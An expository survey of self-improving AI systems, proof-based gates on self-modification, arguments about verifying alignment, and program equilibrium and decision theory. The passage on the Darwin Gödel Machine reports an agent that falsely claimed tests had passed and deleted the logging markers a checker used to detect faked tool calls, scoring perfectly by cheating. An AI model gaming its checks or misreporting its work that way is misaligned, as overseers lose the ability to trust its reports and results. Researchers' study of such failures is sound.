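A program that doubles any whole number it reads always outputs an even number, and one line of algebra proves this for infinitely many inputs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its outputs are always even. An engineer who needs a program with even outputs can ignore this limit, because she can write one that is easy to understand and reject any that is too tangled to analyse. Her method is sound because she accepts only programs she can prove correct, but it is incomplete because she may reject others that are also correct.

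Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives a different reply to Rice's theorem, arguing that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Exhaustive calculation can in principle settle any question about a fixed, finite system, but it may take far too long, so the engineer's freedom to choose her program seems the better reply.

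A gate that requires proof can reject many real improvements. Proving that $q$ improves on $p$ by Moser and colleagues' simple score requires proving that $p$ never outputs 1. If $p$ runs forever without answering, there may be no such proof. A sound gate that relies on proofs in one fixed system therefore misses some improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, its builders could add them to a list of exceptions and miss none.

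### Proving each change or testing it

Schmidhuber accepts this drawback in his Gödel machine. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the utility it should maximise, taking computing time into account. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing with the current code.

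Continuing with the current program would include searching for other new programs, so the proof must also show that it isn't worth waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility function and assuming its axioms are consistent. Consistency isn't quite enough, because axioms about the environment can be consistent and still be false.

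Some of the proofs could be short. For example, if the machine finds a way to double the speed of part of its proof searcher, the benefit over a long lifetime clearly outweighs the time it takes to make the change. But the machine has to ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, and the Löbian obstacle may block proofs about new code that would itself act on proofs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. A new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

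The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with one. In each round it picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then attempts a small set of programming tasks, and the more promising agents attempt more.

Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A greedier version of the search reached only 39.7%, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models never changed, so these gains came from the code around them. Some of the improvement from the SWE-bench run also carried over to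 Polyglot, although no Polyglot task had influenced that run. Its best agent scored 28.9% there, about twice the original agent's score.

The gate to this archive admits any agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. This leniency turned out to be useful. In rounds 4 and 56, a new agent scored below its parent, but its descendants later included an agent better than all its predecessors. If the true scores were also lower, a perfectly sound gate would have rejected both steps, because it compares each update only with the current agent.

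Zhang and colleagues also report that when its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of using the tool. In one case, it wrote that a set of tests had passed when it had not run any of them. The researchers ran the system again to see whether it could fix this problem. The agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool, and a checking program searched the model's own text for those markers, because finding them there would mean that the model was imitating a tool call.

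One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the checking program looked for, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model still invented tool calls, but the program could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents because agents cheated this way more often when they could read it. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

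This failure is simpler than the one in Moser and colleagues' theorem. The gate's evidence came from code that the agent could edit, so the agent didn't need to run or predict the gate.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems score much higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents to modify by how well their descendants perform, solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. In practice, they can only estimate it from test results.

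*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence for each change. The agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line of descent. With the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same agent code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives the system's score on the set of 60 SWE-bench tasks as 78.3%. These systems used different language models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the progress came from better ways of choosing changes.

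In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Improvements to this procedure from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots carried over to grading mathematics. The tests stayed fixed, and the researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other designs change the gate. A system called AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation, and hiding the evaluation makes cheating harder. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent. However, Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the criteria have changed.

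Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems have abandoned proof for statistical tests, and that even the most sophisticated systems still depend on external benchmarks.

### Changes that carry their own proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that proofs are becoming practical again, partly because language models can now write them. Amin proposes that whoever suggests a change must also supply evidence for it, such as a formal proof. A small, trusted program checks the proof and admits the change only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take great skill. A simple checker can therefore approve changes from a much more capable proposer, and nobody has to trust the proposer or predict what it will suggest.

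Amin demonstrates this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The interpreter stores its rule for applying a function as ordinary data, which a running program can replace. The expression (2 3 4) normally has no meaning, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes it mean multiplication, giving 24. The change comes with a proof that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever already worked still gives the same result, so (+ 1 2) is still 3.

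A second proposed change would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would evaluate to 6. No valid proof could show that this is a conservative extension, so the checker rejects it. The interpreter remains a conservative extension of the original no matter how many changes the gate accepts. A program can change the gate's own criteria only through another gate one level up.

This gate would also accept a pointless change that breaks nothing, so a builder would still need tests like the Darwin Gödel Machine's to find out which changes are useful. The builder could combine the two methods, using tests to measure the benefit and proofs to protect whatever must not change. For instance, requiring a proof that the log still marks every real tool call would have stopped the agent that deleted the markers.

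*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that a system under such a rule cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and has to stop for a new check after every change. Both restrictions do make the system slower and less useful, but when the gate rejects a good change, the approved version stays in place. Kumar's point about unclear specifications is a more serious difficulty. Amin's interpreter has an exact specification, but it is much harder to specify what people want from an AI system.

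### The argument that alignment is unverifiable

Gumbau Mezquita's objection is part of a wider argument that no algorithm can permanently certify a general AI as safe. By a general AI he means one that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. He begins with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe.

Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that alignment becomes decidable if developers build AI only from machines guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can check any one fixed, finite system, though perhaps only with an enormous amount of computation. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all possible finite systems, and a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them.

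He then argues that supervision and testing cannot close the gap. A second AI able to audit the first would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. For any finite set of inputs a verifier tests, some program behaves well on those inputs and badly on all the others.

Like Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability, the theorems don't support such a strong conclusion. Gumbau Mezquita says that no universal theorem can settle whether a particular system will ever fail. He also accepts that his theorem about rewriting doesn't apply if the system is allowed to make only certain kinds of change, although he thinks this restriction reduces its capacity to improve.

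One step in the argument is also mistaken. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. He infers that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after the next rewrite. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite deletes all its answers except the one for input 0. If we know the program is safe now, we know the rewrite will make it unsafe. The question is undecidable only for programs whose present status we don't know.

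The inference does hold for some other rules. For example, a rewrite might replace a program's answer to an input we have checked with its answer to one we haven't.

The argument about testing applies only to verifiers that judge a program by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. A verifier that checks a proof about the code can cover every input, as with the program that doubles numbers. It does not have to be as capable as the system it checks, so an endless series of supervisors is not needed. Amin's interpreter is a counterexample to the claim that a system can keep its certification only once it has stopped changing what it computes. The interpreter keeps acquiring new behaviour, and each change preserves the property that the gate protects.

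People still disagree about how much useful change such restrictions would prevent. Amin's example doesn't settle this, because people wrote the interpreter's rules down exactly. A language model's behaviour comes largely from billions of trained numbers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the code around them. Nobody has yet stated exactly what it would mean for such a model to be aligned, so there is not yet a theorem for a proof checker to check.

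## Programs that predict each other from source code

The contrary program that defeats a gate predicts the gate's decision while the gate is trying to predict the program. Any two programs that can read each other's source code can end up trying to predict each other, even if neither is designed to defeat the other.

Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

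| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 each would have got if both had cooperated.

Suppose each player submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium. So are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1. But adding even a comment to one copy's code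 makes both copies defect. To cooperate with programs that are written differently, a program has to predict what they will do.

### Mutual simulation

A program could run its opponent's code to see how the opponent would play against it, then copy that move. This works against simple opponents, but if both programs do it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

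Caspar Oesterheld's repair is to have each program cooperate immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end. It contains $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average, or 20 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this remains true if the two programs use different values of $\varepsilon$.

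The program sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects, but the opponent can't profit from this if $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $p$. The program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p$. In the payoff table, a player starts from 1, gains 2 if the other cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

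$$1+2\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p\big)-p = 1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, this is highest when $p=1$, where it equals 2. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.1.

This method still requires each program to run the other, so a program can't use it on an opponent that needs much more computation than the program can perform.

### Cooperation from proofs

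*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to commit first and mutual defection also looks consistent with their code. By Löb's theorem, if a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S.

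Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let $B$ be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". As before, $\Box$ means "Peano arithmetic proves". Then Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. $\Box A\to B$ and $\Box B\to A$, from the two programs' code.
2. $\Box(A\land B)\to(\Box A\land\Box B)$, because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. $\Box(A\land B)\to(A\land B)$, from lines 1 and 2.
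4. $A\land B$, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem was an obstacle to trusting a successor because an agent could not assume that provable statements about its successor were true. Here, the FairBots' code guarantees that if it is provable that both cooperate, then both do, so by the theorem each can prove that the other will cooperate. The proof doesn't trace either program's search. It also doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate too.

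FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get a payoff of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs a stronger system for the second proof. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that this program cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which lets it cooperate with FairBot and with itself.

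| Program | With an exact copy | With a rewritten copy | With a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulator that sometimes cooperates at once | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot considers proofs of every length, so its search is not guaranteed to finish on a real computer. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell gave the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", to a version that considers only proofs of up to $k$ characters. Critch had already analysed such a program in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Two copies of it cooperate if $k$ is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer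 scientists what two copies would do, none gave the right answer with a valid argument, and most expected both programs to find no proof and defect.

Critch's proof uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Write $\Box_n\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. Suppose the system proves that, for every $k$,

$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k).$$

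If $f$ grows fast enough, there is a threshold $\hat k$ such that the system proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above $\hat k$. For DupocBot, $p(k)$ is "two copies with limit $k$ cooperate", and $f(k) = k$. The required implication holds because each copy cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that the other will cooperate.

The condition on $f$ comes from counting the characters in the proof of Löb's theorem. A single argument of fixed length covers all large values of $k$. Applying it to a particular $k$ mainly requires writing $k$ down, which takes a number of characters proportional to $\log k$. For example, a search limit of $10^{100}$ characters takes only about a hundred digits to write. The system must use a compact notation, because if it wrote 5 as five repeated symbols, writing $k$ alone would use up the whole limit.

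The argument also has to prove that certain proofs exist. Let $\mathcal{E}(n)$ be an upper bound on the length of a proof that a given proof of $n$ characters exists. The theorem requires $f(k)$ to grow faster than $\mathcal{E}(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$ in practical systems. If so, any $f$ that grows faster than $\log k$ is enough, and $f(k)=k$ grows far faster.

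Critch proves that two such programs cooperate even if their search limits differ, provided that both limits are above some threshold and each program may search a little further when the opponent's source code is longer. This extra allowance depends on the length of the opponent's code, not on how long the opponent runs, so a program can predict an opponent that searches much longer than it can.

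DupocBot can also cooperate with the simulating program. That program is certain to cooperate if DupocBot does, and DupocBot cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will. So if such a proof exists, the simulating program does cooperate, and the bounded theorem applies again.

Nobody has worked out how large the limit must be for a specific proof system. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with an experiment that runs the search in a weak system and records the smallest limit at which cooperation appears.

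### True predictions that are too long to prove

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check the theory of limited searches, including DupocBot's cooperation with itself. It also settles the match between DupocBot and CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open.

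Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when their limit is large, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than DupocBot. The four-line argument for FairBot works just as well with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Löb's theorem therefore leads to whichever action the programs take on finding a proof, which may not be the action that benefits them.

When DupocBot plays CupodBot with the same limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In Duclaux and colleagues' proof system, this swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it must be the one that defects. Neither program finds a proof of the action the other takes.

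A related example shows why such proofs can be too long to find. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most $k$ characters that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. Assuming the system proves only true statements, the program finds no proof and defects. Any proof that it defects must therefore have more than $k$ characters.

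This difficulty leaves the outcomes of even some simple-looking matches unknown. One example matches DupocBot against a program that cooperates unless it can prove, within $k$ characters, that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. This program clearly cooperates with DupocBot. But DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove this, which requires showing within $k$ characters that the other program's search of $k$ characters fails. Duclaux and colleagues trace the question to an open problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a system contains no contradiction of up to a given length.

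### A more capable agent that ends up poorer

A program that predicts well may still do badly against a weaker predictor. The standard example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take just a closed box or both the closed box and an open box containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

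| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the closed box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

In the usual version, the predictor is much more capable than the agent. In the variant called "agent simulates predictor", the agent is powerful enough to run the predictor's whole calculation. It learns what the prediction was and treats it as fixed. It then takes both boxes, because doing so gives it an extra \$1,000 either way.

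The predictor can follow this reasoning even though it can't run the agent. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes whatever the prediction is, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets \$1,000. If the agent had been unable to calculate the prediction, it might have taken only the closed box and received \$1,000,000.

The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes this. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to \$1,001,000, then for one that leads to \$1,000,000, and so on down the possible payoffs, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the closed box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. One of them searches for proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic. The other has a limit on proof length but uses ZFC, which can prove that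 whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

| Predictor | Agent | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, limited length | Closed box only | \$1,000,000 |
| ZFC, limited length | Peano arithmetic, no limit | Both boxes | \$1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it can prove in a few lines that the predictor will fill the closed box exactly when the agent takes only that box. From this it proves that taking the closed box alone leads to \$1,000,000, so it takes only that box.

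In the second row, the agent can trace the predictor's limited search to the end. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to \$1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both leads to \$1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent therefore takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this quickly, so the box is empty.

A commenter on the post points out that in the second row the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. Such an agent arguably has no good reason to rely on the predictor and is right to take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking only the closed box would get it nothing, but can't prove that it would get \$1,000,000.

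A bargaining game gives a similar result. A person and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The machine can simulate the person perfectly. The person doesn't know how the machine works but has heard that it is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The machine foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent in this way.

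The person wins only because the machine chooses the best reply to whatever it predicts the person will write. If the machine always wrote 5, anyone who knew this would do best to write 5 too. But a person who wrongly expected the machine to give way would still write 9, and both would get nothing.

### Deciding before the prediction is known

One proposed remedy is for the agent to choose its policy before it calculates the prediction. Updateless decision theory takes this approach to facts the agent observes, but it doesn't yet work for facts the agent learns by calculation, such as this prediction.

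Demski's forum post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes letting an early stage of a logical inductor choose the policy. At that stage, the inductor has not yet worked out the prediction, so it can still believe that a policy of taking one box is correlated with a full box. The agent then takes only the closed box. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. One difficulty is choosing the stage, because a very early one has nearly arbitrary beliefs and a late one has already worked out the prediction.

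*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) suggests a different remedy. When an agent imagines changing its choice, it should also imagine changing everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, this includes the prediction, even if the predictor made it yesterday. The agent therefore compares \$1,000,000 with \$1,000 and takes one box.

The idea is easiest to apply to two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a program treats the other's action as fixed and thinks it will cooperate with probability $p$, it expects $2p$ from cooperating and $2p+1$ from defecting, so it defects. But identical programs given the same input always act alike, so both get 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. A program that considers what would happen if its own output were different should suppose that its copy's output would change too, and then it cooperates.

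For imperfect copies, whether to cooperate depends on how closely the two programs' choices match. Suppose the other program takes the same action as the agent with probability $q$, whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating is then worth $2q$ and defecting is worth $q+3(1-q)=3-2q$, so cooperating is better if $q$ is above 3/4. At $q=0.8$, for example, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4.

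In this example, we assumed a value for $q$. An agent that has only the other program's source code must work out how that program's output would change if the agent's own output changed. Demski and Garrabrant describe the idea that an agent has complete "logical control" over an exact copy of itself, and that this control drops sharply for programs that are only similar. There is no accepted rule for calculating how much control remains.

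### Supposing that a program gives a different output

All of these remedies require the agent to judge what would follow if its program gave an output that it doesn't give. For a deterministic program, assuming that it gives such an output is a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The agent therefore can't use logic alone to determine which consequences to consider.

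The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent that relies on proofs about its own actions can choose the worse option. The agent can take either \$5 or \$10. It searches for a proof of what it would get from each action, then takes the action with the higher payoff. Suppose it first looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get \$0". If it finds one, it takes the \$5. The second half of the statement is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5.

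Searching in a different order avoids this problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that looks first for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, and acts on the first proof it finds, like the agent in the formal Newcomb problem. If this agent could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action led to the best outcome. It would then take the action, contradicting what it had proved. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent cannot prove that it would not take an action.

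This works only when the agent is evaluating its own choice. Suppose we use the same method to find the best output for a program that always outputs "low", where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. We can prove in arithmetic that the program never outputs "medium", so we can also prove that "if it outputs medium, the result is 3". The method may then recommend "medium", although "high" is better. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that logical implication isn't obviously the right way to formalize these suppositions, and they aren't sure that a satisfactory way exists.

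*Functional Decision Theory* doesn't settle this either, since it leaves open how an agent should identify what depends on its decision procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this action". Such an agent is possible, so this supposition contains no contradiction. But the agent would still need to know how a predictor that has read its actual code would respond to an agent with different code.

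### An oracle that lets equals predict each other

The Newcomb example depends on one party being able to calculate further than the other. Giving both parties unlimited computing power does not let them predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each could work out the other's choice, the first would always match and the second would always differ, which is impossible.

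*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by allowing random answers. Its oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

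A program can ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all programs at once, provided each program is certain to stop and output 0 or 1.

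An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that models the world, including any other agents in it, and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}.$$

If the model involves chance, the overall probability is the average of this expression. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and acts on the answer.

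In Matching Pennies, this makes both agents choose heads with probability 1/2. If the first agent chose heads more often, the second would always choose tails, and the first would then do better by choosing tails too. Each agent knows the other's exact probabilities but still can't predict which side the other will choose.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium, there is an oracle that leads the agents to play it. The players are ordinary programs inside one another's models of the world, whereas game theory usually treats players as special objects, separate from the rest of the world.

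Accurate mutual prediction doesn't by itself produce cooperation. These agents treat the other players' strategies as fixed when they compare their own actions, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect and get 1 each. Two FairBots cooperate and get 2 each because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will.

The existence theorem doesn't provide a program that could serve as the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues show how to construct the answers to certain finite sets of questions by finding an equilibrium of a suitable game. The agents also have to consult the same oracle. If two drivers are choosing a side of the road, both driving on the left and both driving on the right are equilibria, and the oracle's answers determine which one they play. If they consulted different oracles, one might choose the left and the other the right.
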